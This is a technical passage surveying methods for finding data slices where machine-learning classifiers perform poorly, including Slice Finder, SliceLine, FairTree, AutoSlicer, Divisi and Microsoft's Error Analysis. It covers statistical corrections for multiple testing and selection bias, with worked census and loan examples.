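Chung and colleagues compared Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg and alpha-investing on the census data, with α up to 0.01. They measured the false discovery rate and the power, which is the chance of detecting a truly weak slice. Their account of the results is inconsistent. They first write that alpha-investing and Benjamini-Hochberg have higher power and a higher false discovery rate than "BH", which must be a slip for Bonferroni. They later call Bonferroni conservative but say it has a high false discovery rate.

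The first sentence is more plausible. For the same p-values and the same α, Benjamini-Hochberg reports every slice that Bonferroni reports and sometimes more, so Bonferroni should miss more real weaknesses and usually raise fewer false alarms. Chung and colleagues also found that alpha-investing was slightly more accurate overall than the other two, which they attribute to its use of the order in which slices are tested. That result comes from one dataset, and they do not explain how they decided which census slices were truly weak.

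#### Why these corrections are not enough

All four procedures assume the p-values are valid. If a leaf's p-value is too small because the tree's boundaries were fitted to the errors, dividing α by the number of leaves does not correct it. Slice Finder has a similar problem. It bins numeric features beforehand, without using the errors, but it tests a slice only if the effect size on the same data is large, so the slices it tests have already been selected for poor performance on that data.

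A Bonferroni correction can account for the tree's choices if *m* counts every rule the tree could have produced, not just the leaves it did. Age in the census data has 2,775 possible ranges, so two features like this would allow about 7.7 million combinations and require a p-value below 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. The loan slice "online and employed under two years" would still pass, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but most small slices would fail, so this approach wastes much of the information in the data.

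### Testing fixed rules on new records

The simplest remedy is to search one part of the data and test the rules on another:

1. Divide the records at random into a build set and an evaluation set before starting the search.
2. Run the whole search on the build set and write down the rules that pass the filters.
3. Without changing any boundary, count the records and errors under each rule in the evaluation set.
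4. Calculate the hypergeometric p-values from these counts, and correct them for the number of rules on the list.

The errors in the evaluation set did not influence the slice boundaries, so the p-values are valid. The correction is much milder too. If the search keeps ten rules, Bonferroni divides α by ten, even if the search went through 3,016 leaves. The evaluation set also gives an unbiased estimate of each slice's error rate.

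Splitting the data leaves fewer records for testing each slice. Suppose a slice of 100 loans has 20 errors, against an overall error rate of 12%. If the rule had been chosen in advance, testing it on the full dataset of 1,000 loans would give a p-value of 0.0105. If an evaluation set of 500 loans contains half of the slice, with 10 errors in 50 records, the p-value rises to 0.060. The stronger slice, with an error rate of 40%, would have 20 errors in 50 records and a p-value far below 0.000001, so the smaller sample matters little there.

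Splitting the data also weakens the search, because it leaves fewer errors for fitting the tree. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, this approach gave valid p-values, but a tree fitted to half of the records found fewer of the true splits.

A single random split can also mislead by chance. In their drift study, Ackerman and colleagues split the data randomly 50 times, each time keeping the error rate the same in both halves and applying the slices found in one half to the other. The same design can show how often a similar slice reappears and the classifier still performs poorly on it in the other half. The 50 results are not independent confirmations, because every split reuses the same records.

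The evaluation set no longer provides an independent test if the analyst adjusts a rule after seeing the result and tests it again on the same records. Related records, such as several mammograms from one patient, should also all be in the same set, or the evaluation set will partly repeat the build set.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

The second remedy uses all the data for the search, then measures how weak the weakest slice looks when there is nothing to find:

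1. Run the search and record the smallest p-value among the slices.
2. Shuffle the correctness labels among the records and leave the features unchanged.
3. Run the entire search again, with the same trees and filters, and record its smallest p-value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 999 times.
5. Add one to the number of shuffled searches whose smallest p-value was at least as small as the real one, and divide by 1,000.

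If nine of the 999 shuffled searches match the real result, the corrected p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The original p-value is only used as a score, so it doesn't matter that it is too small. The shuffled searches choose their boundaries as freely as the real one, which corrects for the tree's choices. They also include the same number of leaves with the same overlaps, which corrects for multiple testing without the independence that Benjamini-Hochberg needs.

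The same shuffled runs can give a rough estimate of how many slices on a list are due to chance. If the real search returns 60 slices and the shuffled searches return 12 on average, about a fifth of the list may be due to chance. Shuffling only the labels inside a finished leaf, or keeping the original trees and recalculating their p-values, would make the comparison invalid, because the slice boundaries would not adapt to the shuffled errors.

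Running 1,000 searches would take about 377,000 small trees for the census data, which is manageable, but 366 million for the mammography data. Shuffling also tests only the broad claim that the errors are unrelated to any of the features. If the classifier has one large weakness, slices that partly overlap it will beat the shuffled searches too. Beating them therefore shows that the errors follow some pattern, but not that each slice is a separate weakness.

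### Allowing for the tree's choices in the test

Selective inference is a branch of statistics that tries to avoid both the lost data and the broad claim. It calculates a p-value that accounts for the algorithm having chosen the comparison being tested. Neufeld and colleagues developed such a test for regression trees, assuming normally distributed outcomes. Nakamura extends the idea to yes-or-no outcomes and the Gini criterion, so it can be applied to error trees.

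When the tree splits a node in two, the algorithm estimates how many errors one side would hold by chance, given that the tree chose this split. It considers every way of rearranging the errors among the node's records that would still lead the tree to the same split, both there and at each earlier node on the path. If the error rate is the same throughout the node, these arrangements are all equally likely. There are usually too many to list, so the algorithm samples them by repeatedly swapping one error with one correct prediction and undoing any swap that would change one of those splits.

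On data without real differences, this test had false alarm rates between 4.2% and 5.8%, close to the intended 5%. The ordinary test's false alarm rates were 35% to 99% on the same kinds of data. However, this test has modest power. Nakamura simulated 400 records with a third-level split between groups whose true rates were 10% and 50%. With independent features, the test detected the difference in 71% of the cases where the tree reached the right part of the data. The tree often didn't reach it, so the overall success rate was 21%. When the gap was 20 percentage points instead of 40, the test detected it in only about 10% of the cases where the tree reached the right part.

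The guarantee applies to one node at a time, so an analyst searching over hundreds of trees still has to correct for the number of nodes. It also does not cover nodes chosen for reporting by an extra rule, such as the filters for size and accuracy. A separate evaluation set also requires a correction for the number of rules tested, but it is easier to use and allows any filters during the search.

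### Bounds for a whole collection of groups

Fairness audits face a similar problem, because an auditor may compare a model's error rates across many combinations of race, sex and age. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives confidence bounds that hold for all groups in a collection at once. An auditor can then look at the results, pick the most worrying group and still rely on its bound.

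One method uses the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement. For each sample, it calculates how far every group's result moves from its original value, scales the movement to allow for group size, and records the largest scaled movement. The 95th percentile of these maximums determines the margin of error for every group. One example tested prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, checking all 1,275 intervals of a numeric feature between 0 and 5 with endpoints in steps of 0.1. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2.

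For a slice search, the collection would have to include every rule the trees could produce. Such bounds would be wide, especially for small slices, but unlike a search for weak slices, they can support the conclusion that no slice above a certain size performs worse than a given level.

Cherian and Candès also offer a less strict procedure for flagging groups that controls the false discovery rate. They applied it to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, divided into 58 groups based on race, sex and age, and flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average, at a false discovery rate of 10%. Testing against a margin is also useful for slice finding, since without one, a large dataset can make trivial gaps significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also tests groups against a chosen tolerance and applies Benjamini-Hochberg to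 the p-values.

### FairTree

Another option is to build the significance test into the tree, so that a node splits only if there is evidence of a real difference. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts this approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational tests. Psychometricians use trees to find exam questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

FairTree starts with all the records and tests whether the model's errors change with each feature. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of features and splits the records on the feature with the strongest evidence of a change. It then repeats this in each part, stopping when no feature is significant or a part has too few records. Debelak offers two versions of the test.

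The permutation test compares the difference in average loss between the two sides of a cut with the differences that arise when the records are shuffled between the sides, by default 5,000 times. For a numeric feature, it tests every possible cut separately, which, as Debelak acknowledges, brings back the problem of multiple tests.

#### The fluctuation test

The fluctuation test examines all cuts at once. Let *R* be a record's residual, which is the prediction minus the true value. Sort the *n* records by the feature, for example from youngest to oldest, and calculate a running total after each record *i*:

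*W*(*i*) = [(*R*₁ − *R̄*) + … + (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)] / (*σ*√*n*),

where *R̄* is the average residual and *σ* is the standard deviation of the residuals. The total starts and ends at zero. If the errors have nothing to do with age, it wanders at random in between. If the model predicts too high for young people and too low for older ones, the total climbs steadily and then falls.

The test statistic is the total's largest distance from zero. For large samples without a real change, this distance exceeds 1.358 5% of the time, so a larger value is significant at the 0.05 level. The cut is at the record where the total is furthest from zero. Choosing the cut this way does not make the test too lenient, because the critical value already allows for a peak at any position.

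The same calculation works for errors coded as 1 and correct predictions coded as 0. Suppose a classifier made 20 errors on 100 people, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If the 50 youngest account for 16 of the errors, the running total after them is (16 − 10)/(0.4 × 10) = 1.5, which is significant. With 15 errors it would be 1.25, which is not significant if this is the highest point. The hypergeometric p-value for 15 errors is 0.011, while the fluctuation test gives about 0.09. The fluctuation test's p-value is higher partly because it also covers unusually low error rates among the young, but mostly because it accounts for choosing the cut after seeing the data.

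The running total uses the exact order of the records, so numeric features need no bins. For unordered categories, FairTree sorts the categories by their average residual on half of the data and runs the test on the other half, so that the same chance errors don't influence both the grouping and its test.

#### Bias and variance

FairTree also distinguishes bias from high variance in a model's errors. In Debelak's example, a program that grades essays is biased against non-native speakers if it consistently gives them lower scores than they deserve. If it grades some of them correctly and others far too high or too low, its errors have high variance, even if they average out to zero. Debelak suggests that bias may require a change to the training objective, while high variance often means that the model needs more or better data on the group.

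The fluctuation test detects bias from the residuals and variance from their squares, each at a significance level of 0.025. If it finds a shift in bias, it subtracts the average residual on each side of the cut before testing for variance, so that the shift does not show up as variance too. The permutation version instead uses a rule of thumb. It attributes a difference to whichever of bias or variance changes at least 1.5 times as much as the other, or to both if neither does.

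For a yes-or-no classifier, the residual is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct prediction. A slice with an average error rate but only false negatives would therefore show up as biased, but a search based on the correctness label would miss it.

#### Simulations against SliceLine

Debelak compared both versions with SliceLine, a faster search algorithm that requires categorical features. The first simulation had five yes-or-no features, one of which shifted the model's average error. At its default setting, SliceLine detected nothing, so the table shows a more sensitive setting. Each figure is the percentage of 1,000 simulated datasets in which the method flagged any feature:

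| Records | No real difference: permutation | Fluctuation | SliceLine | Shift of 0.2: permutation | Fluctuation | SliceLine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 94.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 94.7 |
| 200 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 76.0 | 6.2 | 42.8 | 78.0 |
| 500 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 93.5 | 33.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 17.4 | 100.0 | 13.8 |

Both versions of FairTree kept the false alarm rate near or below 5%, but only the one using the fluctuation test had much power to detect the shift. With 100 records, SliceLine flagged a feature about 94% of the time whether or not there was a shift.

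The comparison partly reflects what each method measures. SliceLine received squared errors, which discard the direction of the error. Before rounding, a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29, while the fluctuation test uses the signed residuals, whose average changes by the full 0.2. SliceLine also has no significance test, so its false alarm rate depends entirely on its settings. A fairer test would apply SliceLine to the signed residuals and check its slices on new data.

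Small groups were harder to detect. With 500 records in total and a shift of 0.25, the fluctuation test found the difference in 31.5% of the datasets when the affected group had 50 records, and in 90.8% when it had 100. The permutation test found it in 19.2% and 28.2%, respectively.

In another set of simulations with 500 records, the fluctuation test correctly identified 89% of the shifts in bias alone, 83% of those in variance alone and 80% of those in both. The permutation version correctly identified 93% of the shifts in variance alone, but only 47% of those in bias and 27% of those in both.

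In one of seven more realistic scenarios, the average error changed at age 15 in a dataset of 600 records. The fluctuation test found this change every time, the permutation test in 10% of the datasets, and SliceLine, with age divided into four bins, in 7%. The fluctuation test had more trouble with correlated features. When the essay topic was the true cause but boys and girls tended to choose different topics, it always flagged something but was right only 66% of the time. FairTree also tests one feature at a time, so like any greedy tree it can miss an XOR pattern.

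#### The census data

To test FairTree on real data, Debelak trained a random forest on the census data and applied FairTree to about 9,000 test records. The classifier was 85.5% accurate. Debelak then added a constant error of 0.35 to its predictions for everyone under 25 and random noise to its predictions for people who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree searched age, weekly working hours, education, and a shuffled copy of age as a control.

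Both versions flagged age, working hours and education, and neither flagged the control, whose p-values were 0.505 and 0.768. The permutation test correctly classified the age fault as bias and the hours fault as variance. The fluctuation test labeled both faults as a mixture, probably because even slight differences are statistically significant in a sample this large. The fluctuation test took 21.6 milliseconds, and the permutation test took 26.4 seconds.

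Debelak then divided age into ten-year bins and also binned working hours. FairTree placed the age boundary at 35 instead of 25, because one bin mixed people with and without the added error. SliceLine missed both added faults on the binned data, which shows how a poor choice of bins can hide a fault with a sharp boundary. It did report men as a weak slice, and that finding is probably real, since Chung and colleagues also found a much higher loss for men than for women.

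One control feature provides little evidence about false alarms, and the simulations provide better evidence. FairTree calculates the loss it reports for each final group from the same records it used to choose the cuts, and its tests don't correct for this. An analyst who wants to know how large a weakness is, not just whether it exists, therefore still needs a separate evaluation set.

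## Other ways to search: one large tree, lattices and exact enumeration

Other slice finders fit a single tree to all the features, go through combinations of conditions one by one, or run an exact search that discards only combinations that cannot affect the result. These methods differ in speed and in the rules they can express, so one may find a weakness that another misses.

### How Slice Finder defines a weak slice

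Chung and colleagues compare the losses in a slice *S* with the losses on all other records, *S*′. A slice must pass two tests. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the groups have the same size or spread:

*t* = (*μ*_S − *μ*_S′) / √(*σ*_S²/|*S*| + *σ*_S′²/|*S*′|),

where *μ* is the average loss, *σ* is the standard deviation of the losses and |*S*| is the number of records. A large *t* means that chance alone would rarely produce the gap. The other test sets a minimum for the effect size:

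*φ* = √2 × (*μ*_S − *μ*_S′) / √(*σ*_S² + *σ*_S′²).

An effect size of 1 means the averages are one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. More data raises *t* but leaves *φ* roughly the same.

These are the values for the first loan example, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct prediction:

| Slice | Records | Error rate | Error rate elsewhere | *φ* | *t* |
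|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, employed under two years | 100 | 40% | 8.9% | 0.78 | 6.2 |
| Employed under two years | 250 | 22% | 8.7% | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| Online | 500 | 14% | 10% | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Small leaf from another tree | 20 | 25% | 11.7% | 0.35 | 1.4 |

At the 0.05 level, *t* must exceed about 1.7. "Online" passes that test, but its effect size is negligible. The small leaf has a larger effect size, but 20 records are too few to rule out chance.

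Slice Finder sorts slices by number of conditions, then by size, then by effect size. The user chooses a number *k* and a minimum effect size *T*, and the tool returns the first *k* slices that pass both tests. It leaves out a slice if a broader rule, using only some of that slice's conditions, already passes.

This exclusion makes the results sensitive to *T*. At *T* = 0.4, the tool reports "online and employed under two years", because neither condition passes alone. At *T* = 0.3, "employed under two years" passes, and the tool no longer shows the narrower slice, whose error rate is nearly twice as high. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that the exclusion may hide the most interesting slices. A user can recover the narrower slice by raising *T* with Slice Finder's slider, but nothing in the first result suggests doing so.

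### The tree search and the lattice search

Slice Finder's tree search fits one error tree to all the features. It examines the nodes level by level and stops once it has found *k* slices. A single tree cannot report overlapping slices in full, and its first split can hide weaknesses that depend on other features.

The lattice search works through the possible rules directly:

1. Divide each numeric feature into ranges. If a categorical feature has many values, keep the most frequent ones and merge the rest.
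2. Calculate the effect size of every slice with one condition.
3. Test the slices that reach *T* for significance, in the order described above, and report those that pass.
4. Add one more condition to each slice that failed either test. Skip any combination that lies inside a reported slice.
5. Repeat the tests on the new slices until there are *k* results or no combinations remain.

Step 4 extends the slices that failed, so a condition doesn't need an effect of its own. The lattice search can therefore find the XOR pattern in the second loan example, where neither feature is informative alone. Both weak cells have an effect size of about 0.3, so the search reports them if *T* is slightly lower.

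The lattice search handles numeric features less flexibly than a tree, because each condition must match one of the prepared ranges and the search cannot join neighbouring ranges. A weakness at ages 33 to 64 would be spread over several ranges, and each would have to pass the tests on its own.

### Experiments with planted slices

To compare the searches, Chung and colleagues planted weak slices in an artificial dataset with two features. They started with a model that classified every record correctly. They then chose random slices, some of them overlapping, and flipped each label in them with a probability of 50%, so the model was wrong on about half of the records in each slice.

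They scored each method by comparing the records in its reported slices with those in the planted slices. Precision is the share of reported records that belong to a planted slice, and recall is the share of planted records that the method reported. Their accuracy measure is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high.

The lattice search scored consistently higher than the tree search, and both did much better than k-means clustering, which groups similar records without using the errors. The order was the same when the researchers planted slices in the census data. Scores were lower there, partly because the data already had weak slices, and reporting one of these counted as a mistake.

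The test favours the lattice search because the planted slices were combinations of prepared values, which are exactly the rules it searches. A planted slice such as "age 33 to 64" would also have tested the effect of the prepared ranges.

#### What the two searches report

Chung and colleagues also list the first five slices that each search found in the original census data. "Married" here means married to a civilian, and the education levels are codes that rise with the amount of schooling.

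| Search | Rule | Records | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Lattice | husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Lattice | wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Lattice | capital gain of 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |
| Tree | married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Tree | not married, capital gain from 7,298 to 8,613, education below 13 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Tree | not married, capital gain below 7,298, education 13 or above, age 28 or above, more than 44 working hours | 855 | 0.43 |
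| Tree | not married, capital gain below 7,298, education 13 or above, age below 28, capital loss above 2,231, and other conditions | 5 | 1.07 |
| Tree | not married, capital gain below 7,298, education above 15, age 28 or above, fewer than 44 working hours | 101 | 0.47 |

The tree splits on marital status first, so all its later slices contain only people who are not married. One of these slices uses four conditions, including two on capital gains, to describe seven people. Each slice from the lattice search uses one condition.

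However, the first three slices in the lattice results describe largely the same group, since husbands and wives together number 13,869, almost as many as the married people. Slice Finder does not remove this overlap because it compares the conditions in the rules, not the records they select.

The other dataset contains 284,000 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Chung and colleagues kept the frauds and an equal number of legitimate transactions. At *T* = 0.4, the tree search found one large slice early, then had to go through many levels to find more. It never found more than seven slices, because the remaining leaves were too small to split. The lattice search did not have this problem. Clustering did badly on both datasets, with an average effect size of about zero.

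#### Speed and sampling

On the census data, the faster search depends on how many slices the user wants. The tree search is faster for fewer than five. For more, it has to go deeper, and the lattice search is faster. At about 70 slices, the lattice search has to add another condition to its rules, and the tree search is faster again. The lattice search can split its effect size calculations across several processors, although each extra processor helps less than the one before.

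Running either search on a random sample also saves time. With 1/128 of the census data, both methods ran about a hundred times faster and kept a relative accuracy of 0.88, measured against the slices they found in the full data.

That sample has about 234 records. The result is plausible because the largest slices are so big. About 110 of the 234 people would be married, but the sample would contain fewer than one person on average from the slice with a capital gain of 3,103. These experiments also treated every slice as statistically significant, which is a generous assumption for 234 records. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to get a quick first look at large weaknesses, but it will miss small ones.

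### SliceLine's score

Sagadeeva and Boehm replace Slice Finder's thresholds and ordering with a single score:

score = *α*(*ē*_S/*ē* − 1) − (1 − *α*)(*n*/|*S*| − 1).

Here *ē*_S is the average error in the slice, *ē* is the average error in the whole dataset, *n* is the number of records and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The whole dataset scores 0. SliceLine returns the *K* highest-scoring slices that have a positive score and contain at least 32 records or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

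In the loan slice "online and employed under two years", the error rate is 3.33 times the average, and the dataset is ten times the size of the slice. The weight decides whether SliceLine reports it:

- at *α* = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 2.33 − 0.5 × 9 = −3.3;
- at *α* = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 2.33 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.8.

The score changes sign at a weight of about 0.79.

The formula is easier to interpret in terms of error coverage. If a slice holds a share *w* of the records and a share *c* of the errors, its error rate is *c*/*w* times the average. Rearranging the formula then shows that the score is positive only if

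*c* > [(1 − *α*) + (2*α* − 1)*w*] / *α*.

At *α* = 0.5, *c* would have to be greater than 1. No slice can hold more than all of the errors, so SliceLine cannot report anything at this weight, although the paper calls it balanced and lists it as the default in the pseudocode. The experiments mostly use 0.95. These are the error rates that a slice needs at two higher weights:

| Share of the records | Error rate needed at *α* = 0.95 | At *α* = 0.99 |
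|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.2 times the average | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.05 times | 1.01 times |

At 0.95, every reported slice, however small, must hold more than 5.3% of all errors. The minimum support also excludes small slices. On the 14,653 census test records it would be 147, which is more than the 122 and 141 people in two of FreaAI's slices.

The score therefore still requires choosing a weight, and the difficulty of that choice led Chung and colleagues to reject weighted scores. An analyst using SliceLine should decide how high an error rate must be to matter in a slice of a given size, and set *α* accordingly.

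### How SliceLine discards rules safely

Adding a condition to a rule can only remove records from its slice, so the slice's size and total error cannot increase. Its average error can rise, because the removed records may be mostly correct predictions. But the limits on size and total error are enough to calculate the highest score that any narrower version of the rule could reach.

In the loan data, the minimum support is 32 records. Suppose a rule covers nine errors. At best, a narrower slice would contain all nine in exactly 32 records, an error rate of 28%. At *α* = 0.95, even this slice would score −0.24, so SliceLine can discard the rule and every narrower version of it without scanning the data again. With ten errors, the best possible score is just above zero, so the search has to continue.

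SliceLine discards a rule for any of three reasons:

- its slice must have fewer records than the minimum support;
- its highest possible score is zero or less;
- its highest possible score doesn't beat the *K* best slices found so far.

The last test becomes stricter as the search finds better slices. The limits also tighten with each added condition. A rule with three conditions has three broader versions with two conditions each, and it cannot cover more records or errors than any of them. If SliceLine has already discarded one of the three, it discards the longer rule too.

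The search is exact because it skips only rules that cannot belong in the result. Slice Finder's lattice search stops when it has *k* slices, so it can miss a slice with one more condition and a much higher error rate.

SliceLine also checks many rules at once. It turns each record into a row of zeros and ones, with one column for every possible condition, and each rule into a similar row. Multiplying the matrix of records by the matrix of rules counts how many of each rule's conditions each record meets. If a rule has three conditions, the records with a 3 belong to its slice. Computers do this multiplication very fast, and the work is easy to divide among machines.

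#### Datasets and running times

| Dataset | Records | Features | Possible single conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 32,561 | 14 | 162 |
| KDD98 | 95,412 | 469 | 8,378 |
| Covtype | 581,012 | 54 | 188 |
| USCensus | 2,458,285 | 68 | 378 |
| Criteo, one day | 192,215,183 | 39 | 75,573,541 |

On Adult, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search rules with up to three conditions. With no limit on the number of conditions, it took at most 68 seconds. Sagadeeva and Boehm note that Slice Finder's lattice search took more than 100 seconds on the same dataset. The comparison is loose, because that search used one worker while SliceLine ran on a machine with 112 virtual processors, and the two tools search for different things. Sagadeeva and Boehm also say that their formulation has no direct baseline.

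In the Criteo data, the minimum support ruled out all but 209 of the 75.6 million single conditions because the rest covered too few records. Searching rules with up to six conditions then took 42 minutes on a cluster with 12 worker machines.

Correlated features make the search harder. In Covtype and USCensus, some groups of columns carry nearly the same information, so adding a condition often removes few records and the minimum support excludes few slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions on such data, so the search is exact only up to that limit.

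#### What exactness leaves open

SliceLine finds the highest-scoring rules that can be built from the prepared ranges, so its results depend on those ranges. The experiments divide numeric features into ten ranges of equal width. At *α* = 0.95, FreaAI's census slice "age 33 to 64" would score 0.31. If the ranges split this slice into five equal parts, each with the same error rate as the full slice, every part would score −0.03. SliceLine would report none of them, although together they contain 80% of the errors.

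An exact search does not protect against chance findings either. SliceLine has no significance test, but Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a short list, a large minimum support and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. That is reasonable for millions of records, where the minimum support is in the tens of thousands, but less convincing for small datasets. In Debelak's simulations, described in the previous section, SliceLine often flagged features that had no effect. An exact search finds the most extreme slice whether or not the classifier is really weak there, so its results need checking on new data at least as much as those of a greedy search.

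### AutoSlicer

Liu and colleagues designed AutoSlicer for metrics that the other tools cannot handle. Slice Finder and SliceLine need a loss for each record, which they then average. Some common measures can't be calculated that way, such as the F1 score, which combines precision and recall over a whole set of predictions. AutoSlicer calculates the chosen metric separately for each slice, then repeats the calculation on 20 random resamples of the data to estimate how much the result varies by chance, and derives a p-value.

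The tool offers three searches. The batch search tests every rule up to a maximum length. The iterative search adds one condition at a time and, like Slice Finder, does not extend slices that are already significant. The priority search first extends the non-significant slices with the lowest p-values, on the assumption that they are the most likely to contain a significant slice. These are the results on 3,918 census records with up to three conditions:

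| Search | Slices tested | Significant slices | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 63,861 | 303 | 114 hours |
| Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 59 hours |
| Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 14 hours |

Only the priority search finished within eight hours on two larger datasets, one with 47,655 records and 65 features and the other with 72,398 records and 16 features.

The priority search tested less than half as many slices as the batch search but reported 71 more. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to the random resampling. If they are right, rerunning the same search could change a substantial part of the list. Using more than 20 resamples would make the p-values more stable but take more time. The default minimum slice size of one record probably adds to the instability. Raising the minimum to 50 cut the number of slices tested on another dataset by 58%.

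AutoSlicer makes sense when the metric cannot be averaged over records. For plain accuracy, its processor time is hard to justify, because SliceLine searched eight times as many census records in seconds.

### Divisi

Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025), in *Divisi*, address tables with hundreds or thousands of features, where even rules with three conditions are too numerous to test. A table of 100 yes-or-no features already allows 1.3 million of them. Divisi tests only rules that match at least one record from a small random sample:

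1. Draw a sample of records, 100 by default. The user can restrict it to misclassified records.
2. For each sampled record, score every single condition that the record meets.
3. Keep the best 50 and extend each with every other condition that the record meets.
4. Repeat up to the maximum rule length, which is three by default. Discard any slice with less than 1% of the data.

This works because a random sample is likely to contain a record from any large slice. If a slice holds a share *w* of the records, the chance that at least one of *m* sampled records belongs to it is 1 − (1 − *w*)^*m*, regardless of the dataset's size. With 100 sampled records, this is 63% for a slice with 1% of the data and 99.4% for a slice with 5%.

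Sampling from the errors is more efficient than sampling from all records. The loan slice "online and employed under two years" holds 10% of the records but a third of the errors. Ten random errors have a 98% chance of including at least one from the slice, compared with 65% for ten random records.

Divisi can miss a slice even when it samples a record from it, because step 3 can discard a condition that only matters in combination. Sivaraman and colleagues use 12 features for the census data, so each person meets only 12 single conditions. The search keeps 50, so it discards none of them. With 2,000 features it can discard single conditions, so Divisi may miss an XOR pattern in a table that wide.

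Sivaraman and colleagues compared Divisi with a lattice search similar to Slice Finder and with a method based on frequent itemsets, which first lists all combinations of values that occur often enough. Both search exhaustively, so they measured how many of the top results Divisi recovered. It recovered more with a larger sample or a higher minimum slice size. Divisi took about as long as the lattice search on 48,000 census records and on 129,000 airline passenger ratings with 22 features. On 200,000 Yelp reviews with 2,000 features, it was up to 100 times faster, and the frequent-itemset method ran out of memory.

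Divisi also finds rules on a build set and displays their error rates on a separate evaluation set. Repeatedly re-ranking the rules by their evaluation results weakens this safeguard. In the census example, the first result is married people with no capital gains or losses. They make up 38% of the evaluation records and have an error rate of 25.3%, compared with 11.6% overall, so they account for about 83% of the errors.

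### Microsoft's Error Analysis

Microsoft's Error Analysis is probably the best-known tool built on a single tree. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes two views, an error tree and a heat map. The error tree shows the error rate, error coverage and number of records for each node. The heat map shows error rates over one or two features that the user chooses.

The user can limit the tree's depth, its number of leaves and the minimum number of records per leaf, and can retrain it on selected features. According to Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio*, the tool helps with this selection by scoring each feature by its mutual information with the errors, which measures how much knowing the feature's value reduces uncertainty about whether the prediction was wrong. This score considers one feature at a time, so it would be zero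 for both features in an XOR pattern. Retraining the tree on different features can reveal overlapping slices. This is a manual version of fitting a tree to every feature set, and the user has to guess which sets to try.

The launch post, *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (besmiranushi, 2021), demonstrates the tool on the census data. The classifier's error rate was 23.65% overall but 96.77% in one node, which contained married people with more than 12 years of education and capital gains above 4,401.

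The example is less informative than it looks. About 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, so a classifier that always predicted the lower bracket would have a similar overall error rate. The node may just describe high earners well, and a weak classifier misclassifies them throughout the dataset. The 96.77% error rate could also come from a group as small as 31 people, with 30 errors. The documentation describes no significance test, so users have to judge from the record counts whether a node is reliable.

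Microsoft still documents the tool as part of the Responsible AI dashboard in its Azure Machine Learning cloud service. The dashboard accepts tables with up to 10,000 columns, but Microsoft advises reducing the data to 5,000 records or fewer, which limits the search for small slices. Development of the open-source version appears to have stalled. Snyk, a software security company, dates the dashboard package's latest release to July 2024 and rates its maintenance as inactive. DepScope's *raiwidgets* page listed the same version in 2026.

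Dataiku's *Model error analysis* describes a plugin that also fits one error tree. The plugin counts a numeric prediction as wrong if the error exceeds a threshold, which it calculates from the distribution of errors.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Overlapping slices | Numeric features | Guarantee | Cost | Statistical control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large tree (Slice Finder, Microsoft) | No | Tree chooses the cuts | None | One tree, but many levels if the user wants many slices | Welch test and alpha-investing in Slice Finder; none described by Microsoft |
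| Slice Finder's lattice search | Yes | Binned | First *k* slices in its ordering that pass the tests | Rises steeply with the number of conditions | Welch test and alpha-investing |
| SliceLine | Yes | Binned | Highest scores up to the maximum rule length | Seconds for Adult, 42 minutes on a cluster for Criteo | Minimum support only |
| AutoSlicer | Yes | Binned | Batch search tests every rule; priority search may miss some | 14 to 114 processor hours for 3,918 census records | P-value for each slice, no correction |
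| Divisi | Yes | Binned | None, but larger samples miss less | Depends mainly on the sample size and the dataset | Separate evaluation data |
| A tree for every feature set (FreaAI) | Yes | Tree chooses the cuts | Covers every set of up to three features, but not every slice | 377 small trees for 13 features; rises with the cube of the number of features | P-value for each slice, no correction |

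FreaAI's method is the only one in the table that allows overlapping slices and chooses its own numeric boundaries, but it does not guarantee that every rule is tested. With 13 features of ten values each, a lattice contains about 294,000 rules with up to three conditions, while 377 trees with three levels of splits have at most 3,016 leaves. The trees test far fewer slices, but their p-values still need the safeguards described in the previous section.

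None of the papers on Slice Finder, SliceLine, AutoSlicer and Divisi compares its method with fitting a separate tree to every feature set. The results for Slice Finder's tree search are a poor substitute for that comparison, because its main faults come from using only one tree. Debelak's comparison of FairTree with SliceLine also uses a single tree, though that tree has built-in significance tests.

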